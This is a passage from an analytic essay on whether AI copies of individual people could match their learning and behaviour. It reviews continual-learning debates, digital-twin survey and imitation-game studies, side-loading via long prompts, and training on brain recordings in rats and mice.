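One commenter replied that the model has more than one pass to understand the books. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation, and build on it later. The network also keeps some of its internal activity from earlier tokens, which could serve the same purpose as changed weights. Training by reward, which reinforces whatever the model did when it succeeded, might teach it to write explanations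 suited to its own way of reading and to try another when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this.

Byrnes answered that the model's notes are like another textbook to it. Since its weights haven't changed, it reads the notes as if someone else had written them, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. If a mathematician could send her notes back in time to her younger self, they would save her younger self very little work, because she would still have to learn everything in them.

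The commenter is right that notes lengthen the chain, since a conclusion from the last layer of one pass can reach the first layer of the next. But each token carries very little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 tokens. Notes will therefore work best for lessons that are easy to put into words, such as "the shop shuts at five", and less well for those that are much harder to express, such as how to tell when a daughter is lying.

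Most of what Anna learns in a year will also be much more familiar to the copy than linear algebra is to the model in the thought experiment. If she retrains as an accountant, a copy that began as a general model of human beings may already know a good deal of accounting. It would then know too much, and to match her it would have to learn as slowly as she does and misunderstand the same things along the way.

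### Tests of learning from the input

The Breakout example suggests a simple test, which Byrnes proposed when commenters cited research that trains one network to imitate another program's whole learning history. Researchers could end the demonstrations before the program had finished improving, then check whether the frozen imitator went on to play better than anything in them. Byrnes had read several such papers and found no case of this. He compared their results to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game boss, then beating it yourself in two. The viewer has learned how to beat the boss, which is different from learning how to learn. A commenter who had offered one paper as a counterexample conceded that he had misread its graph.

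Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network went on learning successfully until step 100. This is a modest success, but the rule uses only how often the player has tried each machine and how much it has paid out, so the case is closer to the bus example than to the textbook example.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. In the closest work to it, *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed models of this kind a few Python programs, asked for new ones, and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models' only correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples.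 Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better, although the models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger.

This mildly supports Byrnes, but these models are small by current standards, and they were given a handful of examples instead of a textbook. Their training text also came from badly scanned pages. In tests by Levine and colleagues, text from conventional scanning software was 30% as useful for training as human transcriptions of the same books, and a simple clean-up raised that to 70%.

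*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on material that was new to them. Experts wrote or adapted 500 documents, including the complete legal system of an invented country, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the documents, the model the researchers checked solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When the models had to infer laws from experimental data or work inside a simulated environment, the average fell to 11.8%.

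These scores make the models look worse than they are. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every item on a checklist (*From Context to Skills*, 2026). The checklists in CL-bench have 16.6 items on average, so a model that passed each item independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Dou and colleagues also found that many failures occurred because models ignored what was in the document. Better training might correct that, and stronger models have come out since. An invented legal system also relies on ideas the models already had, such as contract and precedent. The low scores therefore show that learning from the context window was unreliable in early 2026, but they don't show that it has the limit Byrnes describes.

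*From Context to Skills* tests something like the commenter's proposal. The model receives a short file of written "skills" along with the new document, and its weights don't change.

### Letting the weights change

The makers of a copy could instead let its weights change after the recording ends. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented in October 2026. While in use, their model holds new information in short-term memory. It then stops taking input during a period they call sleep, moves the information into its long-term weights, and practises on examples it generates itself. The model learned to translate into one unfamiliar language after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas ordinary further training caused forgetting.

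The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a less promising attempt, in which a model edited its own weights directly. The best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as a person's learning does. The newspaper found no independent replication.

Cole Wyeth, who wants to align AI by imitating people, is inclined to bet that modest methods, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning, will be enough. He had long argued that language models can't learn much from their context windows, but says this view has made his predictions worse.

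*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about treating higher scores after such training as evidence that a model has absorbed the material it was given. In context distillation, a model learns to answer as it would with helpful material in front of it. Scores on competition mathematics rose substantially even when the material didn't contain the right solution, and shuffled solutions sometimes worked better than the correct ones. A copy might similarly become more capable after a year of updates without learning what Anna would have learned from that year.

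Byrnes agrees that changing the weights could count as real continual learning, but he objects that the copy would then be partly the product of imitation and partly of whatever method updates it. He imagines a program that imitates people who are always nice to the ghosts in Pac-Man. The program would be nice to them too, but would soon stop if it then learned from the game's score. Similarly, a method that rewarded Anna's copy for being useful might gradually remove her bad temper or her loyalty to her brother.

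### Searching for Anna's way of learning

In a forum discussion of this problem with Byrnes, Wyeth argued that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes replied that one could say the same of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. He asked whether an imitator that had watched AlphaZero improve from nothing to a grandmaster's rating of 2,500 could reach 3,500 by itself, with frozen weights. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points higher is expected to take 99.7% of the points. Wyeth said that present methods certainly couldn't do this, but that a future imitator could if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

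They came closer together when Byrnes restated the proposal as a search. Engineers would write down a large family of learning rules, then look for the one that best fits a particular person. If *U*ψ is the rule with settings ψ, they would choose ψ and the starting weights θ₁ to minimise

$$L(\psi,\theta_1)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_k\mid h_k),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=U_\psi(\theta_k,e_k).$$

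The penalty is the same as in behavioural cloning, except that the weights now change from moment to moment throughout the record. When the record ends, the copy goes on applying the same learning rule to whatever happens to it. It makes the millions of changes itself, so it no longer has to imitate them with temporary activity. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle, so the method answers his objection if the family of rules includes one close enough to the way Anna learns.

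The record would contain evidence about how she learns, because it shows her changing her mind thousands of times. Suppose she meets a friend every week and trusts him to be on time with probability 0.8, and that this is also the probability that she turns up on time herself. When he is late, her trust falls by some fraction of its value. If the fraction is a tenth, it falls to 0.72, and if it is a half, to 0.40. Now suppose the record contains 50 such occasions, each starting from a trust of 0.8, and that she is on time for the next meeting after 36 of them. The odds in favour of a tenth rise by a factor of

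$$\left(\frac{0.72}{0.40}\right)^{36}\left(\frac{0.28}{0.60}\right)^{14}\approx 36{,}000.$$

Larger changes of mind are rarer. Few people lose their faith or forgive an affair more than once, and Anna may have done neither. The copy would then have to rely on how other people have changed, as it does for spiders.

In practice, the search would take a huge amount of computation. The weights in year 20 depend on everything that happened before, so to score each candidate rule, engineers would have to run it through the whole record. Byrnes says that even ambitious searches for learning algorithms cover only about 100 bits of possibilities, far less information than a learning algorithm's source code contains. But even 100 bits allows about 10³⁰ candidates. Engineers could instead use slopes to improve the rule gradually, as in ordinary training, but they would have to trace the effect of each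 adjustment through as many as 420 million later updates.

Before a copy could go on learning as the person would, somebody would also have to invent a good continual-learning method. Wyeth concedes this, but argues that imitation could then adapt the method to a particular person. Byrnes thinks people could build a machine that learns as humans do, but only by working out how the brain learns. If he is right, behavioural emulation would need much of the brain science it was supposed to avoid. The makers might only have to do that work once, since people presumably share most of their learning machinery, but they would still need a record of each person to fit the details that differ.

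### Drift

Even a copy that learned exactly as Anna does would grow apart from her once their experiences differed, as Egan's jewel did from the man it imitated. Suppose that each day there is a 99% chance that Anna and her copy make the same choices on everything that affects later days. After 69 days, the chance that they have never diverged is about 50%.

This isn't a fault in the copy, since chance events would probably lead Anna herself in different directions if she could live through the same year twice. If she spent a year with a new baby while the copy answered emails, their disagreements afterwards wouldn't show that the copy was a bad one. The fair test is whether the copy changes as she would have changed given the same experience.

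Engineers could run part of this test on the record itself by training the copy on the first 15 years, then giving it everything Anna saw, heard and did over the last five, moment by moment, and checking its predictions as it went. If its predictions got steadily worse, it would not be keeping up with her changes. The jewel passed a similar test for 28 years. But each prediction in Anna's test would start from her actual history, so the copy would never have to deal with the results of its own choices.

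The copy would also have some experiences with no counterpart in Anna's life, starting with discovering that it is a copy. Her record can't show how she would take that news. Wyeth mentions a more extreme case, a copy that runs for 1,000 years. He says it isn't even clear what the right answer would be, since no human has lived that long.

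## How closely do today's models reproduce particular people?

The skeleton AI is still a thought experiment, but researchers have built thousands of digital twins, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as one particular person. Most are general-purpose models prompted with a description of the person or the person's answers to other questions. Their weights encode what people are like in general, and everything specific to the person has to fit in the context window. Researchers usually test the twins with questionnaires and text chats.

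### Matching survey answers

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life story and their views on current issues, and the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants also completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and they played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it predict that person's answers and their choices in the games.

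The study became known for the 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey that it reported in 2024. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this figure is adjusted for how consistently people answered the survey themselves. The participants took it again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The twins therefore gave the person's answer less than 85% of the time.

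This scaling is reasonable because someone who wavers between "agree" and "strongly agree" may choose differently on different days, and a twin shouldn't be penalised for missing that choice. But the scaled figure is not a percentage of the best possible score. If a person drinks coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the rest, two mornings picked at random will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts coffee is right 80% of the time, so its scaled score would be 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

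A later revision of the study, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the unscaled figures for 150 survey questions. The last column of the table shows each figure divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Scaled |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| A twin given demographics, such as age and race | 60.4% | 76% |
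| A twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| A twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving the most common answer to each question, whoever the person is, earns a scaled score of 75%, so a score of 87% is still well short of a perfect copy. With the interview, the twins closed half of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. Adding survey answers closed two-thirds of it, which is a real gain from a single afternoon's data.

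Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored 75.2% when given an individual's interview and survey answers. Without the training it scored 69.0%, and when trained and tested with demographics alone it scored 62.2%. Data about other people therefore improved the model's performance, as the earlier argument about population priors suggests, but the model also needed a good deal of information about the individual.

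The extra information didn't help in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with someone or whether to trust them with it. Twins with the interview and survey answers missed the person's choice by an average of 0.29 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographics. People's own choices differed by only 0.21 two weeks later, so the twins had room to improve. The twins also tended to choose more like someone trying to maximise their earnings than the participants did. People's accounts of their lives evidently helped the twins predict their opinions more than their choices with money at stake.

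### Low error, wrong person

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on questions further from the material used to build them. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, preferences and circumstances. The 19 new studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone would be to share a particular article. For each person, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 all of the earlier answers and had it complete the same studies as that person.

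The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. On this measure the twins scored 74.8%. Twins given only demographics scored 74.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

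Average error can be a misleading measure of how well a model reproduces a particular person. Suppose Anna and four neighbours rate how much control they have over their lives, from 1 to 7, and two models predict their answers.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ella | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 |

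Model A is more accurate than Model B, at 87% compared with 83%. But it makes the same prediction for everybody, and it is least accurate for Anna and Ella, the two people with unusual answers. Model B gets every difference between the neighbours right but everyone's actual answer wrong. A copy of Anna would have to get both her answers and her differences from other people right.

A correlation across people measures whether those who give higher answers also get higher predictions. It is 1 for Model B. Model A predicts the same answer for everyone, so its predictions can't distinguish between people. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for twins given only demographics. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so on a typical question the full twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. On one question, about feeling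 a lack of control, the extra personal data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

The original version of Park's study reported much higher correlations, but it compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that comparison with little information about the individual, because most people tend to agree more strongly with the same statements.

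The twins were also too similar to one another. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, their answers varied less than the human answers did. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.175 from the answer of a model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from the answer of the person it was supposed to represent. The twins tended to be more accurate for people with moderate political views, which we would expect if the personal data had moved the twins' answers only partway from a typical answer.

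Some of the errors fit the worry that a model, like an actress, may know more than the person it is imitating. On questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to answer perfectly when the people did not. The twins also reproduced people's tendency to stick with the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new one. The famous result was probably in the model's training data, in which case the model was repeating what psychologists had written about people in general.

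Changing the language model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original survey data. The best correlation was still only 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off. Stronger models released since then may do better.

### More data about the person

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) obtained a correlation of 0.59 using data that was not collected for building digital twins. The data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed households since 1984. For 500 people in the 2023 wave, they gave three freely available language models up to 766 of each person's answers and tested the models on another 183 questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, compared with about 65% for a model with no information about the person.

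More information did help here. In one set-up, accuracy rose from 70.6% with basic demographics to 76.2% with all the answers. The gain was nearly four times as large on questions where the model's default answer was often wrong as on those where it was usually right, so the twins were capturing some of the differences between people. The models achieved most of the gain with three-quarters of the answers.

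The comparison with Peng's 0.20 is less encouraging than it looks, because the two studies used very different questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose their test questions at random from the same pool as the answers they gave to the models. They removed near-duplicates, but many remaining questions covered related facts about work, income, housing and migration. A model given someone's job and rent can make a good guess at their income without any information about how they think. Only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. The snapshot also left out most of the panel's history, so the study didn't test whether decades of answers from one person would make a better twin.

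The study also found that when the models had all the information, they were more accurate with the raw questions and answers than with a written summary of them. For example, one woman chose the lowest of six points when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take attention away from her. The summary included only that she doesn't get annoyed, not how strongly she felt about it. This kind of loss is a reason to doubt that a written description could replace video, as a commenter on the proposal to record a thousand lives had suggested.

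In interviews and surveys, people answer questions about themselves. The record used in behavioural emulation would consist mostly of things people did for other reasons, and Facebook posts are closer to that. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used posts from 125 people who had also taken a personality test. They gave each person's posts to four language models, which then answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. For comparison, they also ran the models without any posts and drew random scores from the general population's distribution.

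The posts did not consistently improve the predictions. For openness to experience, which includes curiosity and imagination, one model's average error on a five-point scale was 0.49 when it had read the posts, and another's was 0.47 when it had read nothing. GPT-4's average error with the posts was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the random scores. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter. It described nearly everyone as fairly open, which kept its average error low because most of these Facebook users were fairly open.

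Giving the models more of a person's posts didn't reliably help either. As GPT-4 read more of the six longest collections, its errors sometimes fell and sometimes stayed flat or rose. In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models the person's actual personality scores and asked them to fill in the questionnaire to match. Only GPT-4 did this convincingly, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. So some of the failures came from the models' inability to turn a correct description of someone into the right answers, not from a lack of evidence.

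These results are weak evidence against behavioural emulation, because the models were old and mostly small, and each person's posts averaged only 867 words. Still, the results show that the amount of data matters less than what it reveals about the person. Seven hundred answers about someone's circumstances helped predict more answers of the same kind, while extra status updates did little to show how conscientious a person was.

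### Fooling friends

Conversation is a harder test in some ways, because the twin has to produce its own replies instead of choosing from a list. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) devised the Personal Imitation Game, a contest similar to Sandberg and Bostrom's personalised Turing test. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, someone the judge knows and another player pretending to be that person. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the judge can't ask about a shared holiday.

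The lead author built a system to impersonate him. His archive contained 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, of which he had sent about 39%. He added a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current conversation and gave them, along with the other material, to the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. It didn't train a model on any of this data.

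Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part without being told that one player was an AI. In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the judges chose the system in seven. In another 20 rounds, it competed with the author himself, and the judges chose the author in 13.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. Judges tossing coins would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about 26% of the time. If judges could identify the author in 65% of rounds, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that they do better than chance.

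The game may also be a weak test. In a version with only human players, judges identified the person they knew in 17 of 30 rounds, also no better than chance. If people can't tell one friend from another in a ten-minute chat about an elephant, their failure to tell the system from the author doesn't show that the two are much alike. The author also had to hold two conversations at once, which may have made him less like himself.

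The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The system had learned the author's verbal habits but overdid them. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and wrote "let's gooooo" at the start of a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. It also got some of his reactions wrong. One judge called a player incompetent, got no response, and remarked that the real author "would've pushed back". The system's instructions to stay on topic may partly explain this. To the judge, though, the system had misjudged the author's disposition in a way that a stranger would miss.

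That difference between friends and strangers also appeared in the Individual Turing Test, an experiment using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that acquaintances ranked several possible replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. The AI methods failed to convince these acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Training a model on the messages best captured the volunteer's everyday style, while methods that looked up relevant messages did better on opinions and preferences. The system that sounds most like a person may therefore not best represent what they think.

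In an earlier experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writing. Experts on his work could distinguish his real answers from the model's more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation on a larger scale. Models read a person's earlier posts or messages and tried to pick that person's real reply from four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.2% and GPT-5 scored 71.2%. On a smaller set of questions, a majority vote of human judges scored 66% and GPT-5 scored 60%. The models were best at matching people's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching their tone and recalling facts from their past.

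These figures probably make the task look easier than it is. For the social media part, Du and colleagues kept the cases in which the real reply was most similar to the person's earlier posts, relative to the wrong options. People's less typical replies, which would be the hardest for a copy to get right, are therefore more likely to be missing. Some of the subjects were characters in novels rather than real people. When GPT-5 had to write a reply itself, a judge, which was also GPT-5, picked that reply as the most fitting option in only 48.5% of cases.

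### Side-loading by long prompt

In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) took the term "sideloading" from Egan's *Zendegi* and tried something similar with a language model and no brain scanner. Alexey Turchin wrote a file of facts about himself, which grew to about 300,000 tokens, and a second file of about 800,000 tokens of long-term memories, mostly diaries from the past 15 years. General instructions explain how to use the files and tell the model that it is a superintelligence able to model a person. Turchin then asks it questions, corrects its mistakes by adding facts or rules, and tries again.

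He puts the most predictive facts first. Age, nationality and native language affect a great deal of what someone says, while the name of a former literature teacher matters only if somebody asks about her. This is a sensible way to use limited space, but unlike camera footage, it depends on his own judgement of which facts predict his behaviour.

Turchin estimated that his side-load got 70% of facts about his life right and captured 20% of his "vibe", meaning his style and personality. He put its ability to produce original insights like his own at close to zero. These figures are his own impressions, supplemented by samples he showed to two friends. He also noted that his sense of what sounded like him became less reliable with use, and that a person might start to learn from the chatbot, which would make the two agree more without improving the copy.

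The side-load failed in ways familiar from the larger studies. It made Turchin more aggressive and vulgar than he is, apparently because the language model's assumptions about men of his age and nationality overrode what he had written about himself. It also once traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings with technology, to events in kindergarten, an explanation he found logical but had never thought of. If the side-load asserts this about its own past, it has a belief that Turchin didn't have until he read the explanation.

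### Video, and reactions nobody has recorded

None of these twins learned from video. Turchin thinks recording someone's life around the clock would miss too much, because the most important events happened long ago, in private or in the person's head. He still recommends recording conversations. A supporter of the skeleton AI could answer that a camera also records things people would never think to write down.

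The closest well-known experiments used video recorded from a child's point of view. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of footage from a head camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match images from the camera with the words people were saying, and could then often pick the right picture out of four for a word such as "ball". In *Self-Supervised Learning of Video Representations from a Child's Perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of similar footage.

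These networks learned about what the child saw. They were not trained to predict whether the child would reach for the ball, cry or crawl away, so they are not even crude copies of the child. They were also trained on only 61 hours of video, about 0.05% of what the skeleton AI would see in 20 years.

The twins were also built from very little information about each person. An answer to a question with five options contains at most 2.3 bits, so 500 such answers contain fewer than 1,200. The earlier illustration assumed that specifying a person might take ten million bits, even with a good population prior. The message archive in the Personal Imitation Game was much larger. If the author's own messages averaged seven words, they would contain about six million bits at one bit per character. But the system used only about 25,000 tokens of the archive at a time, and the model's weights never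 changed. A defender of behavioural emulation can reasonably say that these experiments did not test the proposal.

Most of the tests also stay close to things the person has already talked about. Someone who describes their politics in an interview will later answer questions about politics, and a twin can often infer those answers from the interview. In the economic games and Peng's new studies, people had to respond to something new, and the personal data added little or nothing to accuracy. People's own inconsistency, especially on unfamiliar questions, may partly explain this. These tests come closest to an unrecorded situation, but they involve only mild choices on a screen. None of the studies compared what a person and their twin did when faced with anything like Anna's first spider.

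## Would recordings of the brain close the gap?

Training a copy on recordings of a person's brain activity as well as their behaviour falls between behavioural emulation and whole-brain emulation. In Egan's stories, the jewel's teacher does this with a web of sensors, and Nasim attempts it with an MRI scanner.

### Matching the brain as well as the behaviour

Gwern described a version of this idea in 2018 in *WBE and DRL* (whole-brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning), crediting it to an online commentator called starspawn0. Engineers train a network on an ordinary task, such as recognising objects, and add recordings of people's brain activity or eye movements as "side data" to guide it. For example, a network analysing a road scene could learn from drivers' eye movements which parts matter. Gwern compares this to knowledge distillation, with a human brain as the teacher.

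To apply the idea to Anna, engineers could add a second penalty to the one for behaviour:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_k\mid h_k)+\frac{c}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert r_k-Rz_k\rVert^2.$$

*r*ₖ is the recorded activity of her brain at moment *k*, and *z*ₖ is the activity inside the copy's network. *R* is a table of numbers, also learned in training, that translates the copy's activity into a prediction of hers, and *c* sets how much the second penalty counts. Two copies that predict Anna's actions equally well can now receive different penalties. If one man hands in a lost wallet out of honesty and another because he thinks he is on camera, their brain activity probably differs even though their actions are the same. Training on brain activity could therefore favour a copy that shares the person's motive.

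Gwern suggested showing the same pictures to many people, recording their brains, and repeatedly adjusting one network towards each person's activity in turn. The result would capture what human brains have in common rather than copy any particular person. He cited early experiments in which gaze data helped a program shorten sentences and scalp recordings helped another classify music. He found it remarkable that such crude signals helped at all, but acknowledged that simpler methods with more data usually did better.

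Gwern's later proposal, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, addresses how to model a specific person. Engineers would train a model on as many brains as possible, then scan only the regions of one person's brain that most distinguish that person from others. The better the general model, the less they would have to scan. One difficulty is that the existing data comes from different brains. The recordings of single neurons may come from one mouse, the scalp recordings from a second and the wiring diagram from a third. Gwern would use measurements of the whole brain to work out how these pieces of data fit together, but admits that he is vague about the method.

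### Predicting a choice from older and older data

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth uses brain recordings differently. Gwern's network has to predict the recordings, whereas Wyeth's copy receives them as input, along with other measurements of the body, and has to predict what the person does next. If *b*ₖ is this data at moment *k*, the penalty is

$$L_\tau=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_k\mid h_k,\,b_{k-\tau}),$$

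where τ is the age of the data. Training starts with τ near zero and increases it in stages. Wyeth gives no timetable, but the afternoon biscuits show what each stage would teach the copy.

1. With data from the last instant, the copy can detect the signal that her brain is already sending to her hand. It predicts almost perfectly but learns nothing about why she takes a biscuit.
2. With data from ten seconds earlier, she has perhaps not decided yet, but signs of hunger are already there. The copy has to learn that she accepts when she is hungry.
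3. With data from that morning, the copy has to work out how hungry she has become since then, given what she has eaten.
4. Eventually the data is so old that it serves only as a starting point, and the copy keeps track of her state by itself.

This might produce more than an imitation of Anna's behaviour. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the data gives the copy information about her inner state, *x*, as it was τ moments ago. To work out her present state, the copy has to apply something like her own rule, *f*, once for each moment since then. By their definitions, a copy that learned *f* would be an emulation.

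Closing the gap would require recordings that capture most of *x*, and no such recordings of people exist. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that MRI scanners and scalp electrodes cover the whole brain but can't distinguish individual neurons. Electrodes inside the brain can distinguish them, but can record only up to several thousand at once. Nobody has recorded every signal from even 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

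Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle, though, is getting the copy to predict Anna without learning to predict the rest of the world. Suppose she jumps because her phone rings. If the record includes the ring, the copy only needs to know how she reacts to phones. If the microphone missed it, the copy can lower its penalty by learning when her friends tend to call. Wyeth would therefore train the copy in a very carefully constructed environment, but he isn't sure how difficult that would be. Such an environment would also exclude most of the ordinary life that the skeleton AI was supposed to learn from.

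The later stages have a weakness too, because Anna becomes harder to predict as the data gets older, and training may again favour an alien actress over a simulation. Wyeth hopes that by then the network will already have settled on simulating her. He gives no experimental evidence for this, and describes the problem as one of understanding how networks generalise.

### A virtual rat

Researchers have made the relevant comparisons in animals, where they can record individual neurons. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network that imitates an animal's behaviour comes to resemble its brain. They trained a neural network to move a realistic simulated rat body, rewarding it for reproducing the movements of real, freely moving rats. They also recorded neurons in the real rats' motor cortex and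 sensorimotor striatum, two brain regions that help control movement.

They then tried to predict those neurons' activity from the real rat's movements and, separately, from the activity inside the network as the virtual rat made the same movements. The network's activity gave better predictions than any feature of the movements did. *Author Correction* (2025) reports that a programming error had excluded many usable cells. The corrected analysis includes 2,654 neurons in the striatum and 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions are unchanged.

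This result favours behavioural emulation, because the network learned from movements and its inner activity still came to resemble the rats'. Aldarondo and colleagues think the network and these brain regions both perform inverse dynamics, which means working out what forces will produce a desired movement. The review *The embodied brain* (2026) describes similar work on a simulated mouse foreleg with 50 muscles. Researchers replayed real movements in the model to infer muscle signals they could not measure, and these signals were related to activity in the mouse's cortex.

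A real rat and its virtual counterpart have to push against the same weight to rear up, so the body's physics largely sets the problem and their controllers face nearly the same one. Even so, movement doesn't determine the signals behind it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the method to flies, worms and stick insects in *MIMIC-MJX*, and point out that many combinations of muscle activity can produce the same movement. Their training narrows the choice by penalising wasted energy. Physics offers no comparable way to narrow down why Anna distrusts her brother.

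The virtual rat also makes fewer decisions than a real one. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the network receives the poses that the real rat is about to adopt and computes how to reach them. It imitates how a rat walks to the corner of the cage, but the wish to go there has to come from elsewhere. Most of what people mean by beliefs and dispositions concerns such wishes.

The imitation also drifts over time. Zhang and colleagues trained their network on five-second clips and tested it on 22 three-hour recordings from seven rats. Its typical error was about 7 mm, less than 5% of a rat's length. But errors built up, and whenever the virtual rat strayed too far, the program put it back in the real rat's position. About 83% of runs lasted two minutes without such a correction. That is far longer than the training clips, but a copy that has to act on its own would need to run much longer without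 being corrected.

### Mice watching films

Gwern's plan of learning from many brains and then adapting to one has worked well for part of the mouse brain. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the mice watched films. They trained the core of a network on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons. For each new mouse, they kept this core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal, which accounted for where its eyes were pointing, how alert it was, and how each of its neurons combined the features the core extracted.

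Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by their correlation with real activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise in the recordings. A network trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour of data from that mouse to score above 0.65 on new films, while a network with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes.

The next test used kinds of images absent from the network's training, including moving dots and drifting patches of stripes. With the shared core and 16 minutes of ordinary film from a new mouse, the network scored above 0.55 on the stripes. A network trained on that mouse alone again needed more than an hour of data to do as well. Data from other mice therefore replaced about three-quarters of the data otherwise needed from the new mouse. This result directly measures how much a population prior helps, but only for mouse vision, which may vary much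 less between individuals than people's opinions do.

The network's success with stripes is encouraging but limited evidence that it can predict responses in unrecorded situations. Although the stripes were new, films are full of edges and movement, so the cells that respond to stripes had presumably been active throughout the training. The network also predicts only how a mouse's visual cortex responds to what the mouse sees, not what the mouse does.

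### Circuits that never fired

Anna's fear of spiders might depend on a circuit that has never been used at all. Suppose that a neuron which starts a fear response receives signals from two others. One of them responds to things that fall towards her, with activity *a*, and the other to small leggy shapes, with activity *s*. The fear neuron's activity is

$$y=w_1a+w_2s,$$

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the strengths of the two connections. Things fall towards Anna quite often, so a recording of all three cells would soon reveal *w*₁. If she never sees a leggy shape, *s* is always zero, and the recording is the same whether *w*₂ is nothing or enough to make her scream. The spider argument applies to brain activity exactly as it does to behaviour.

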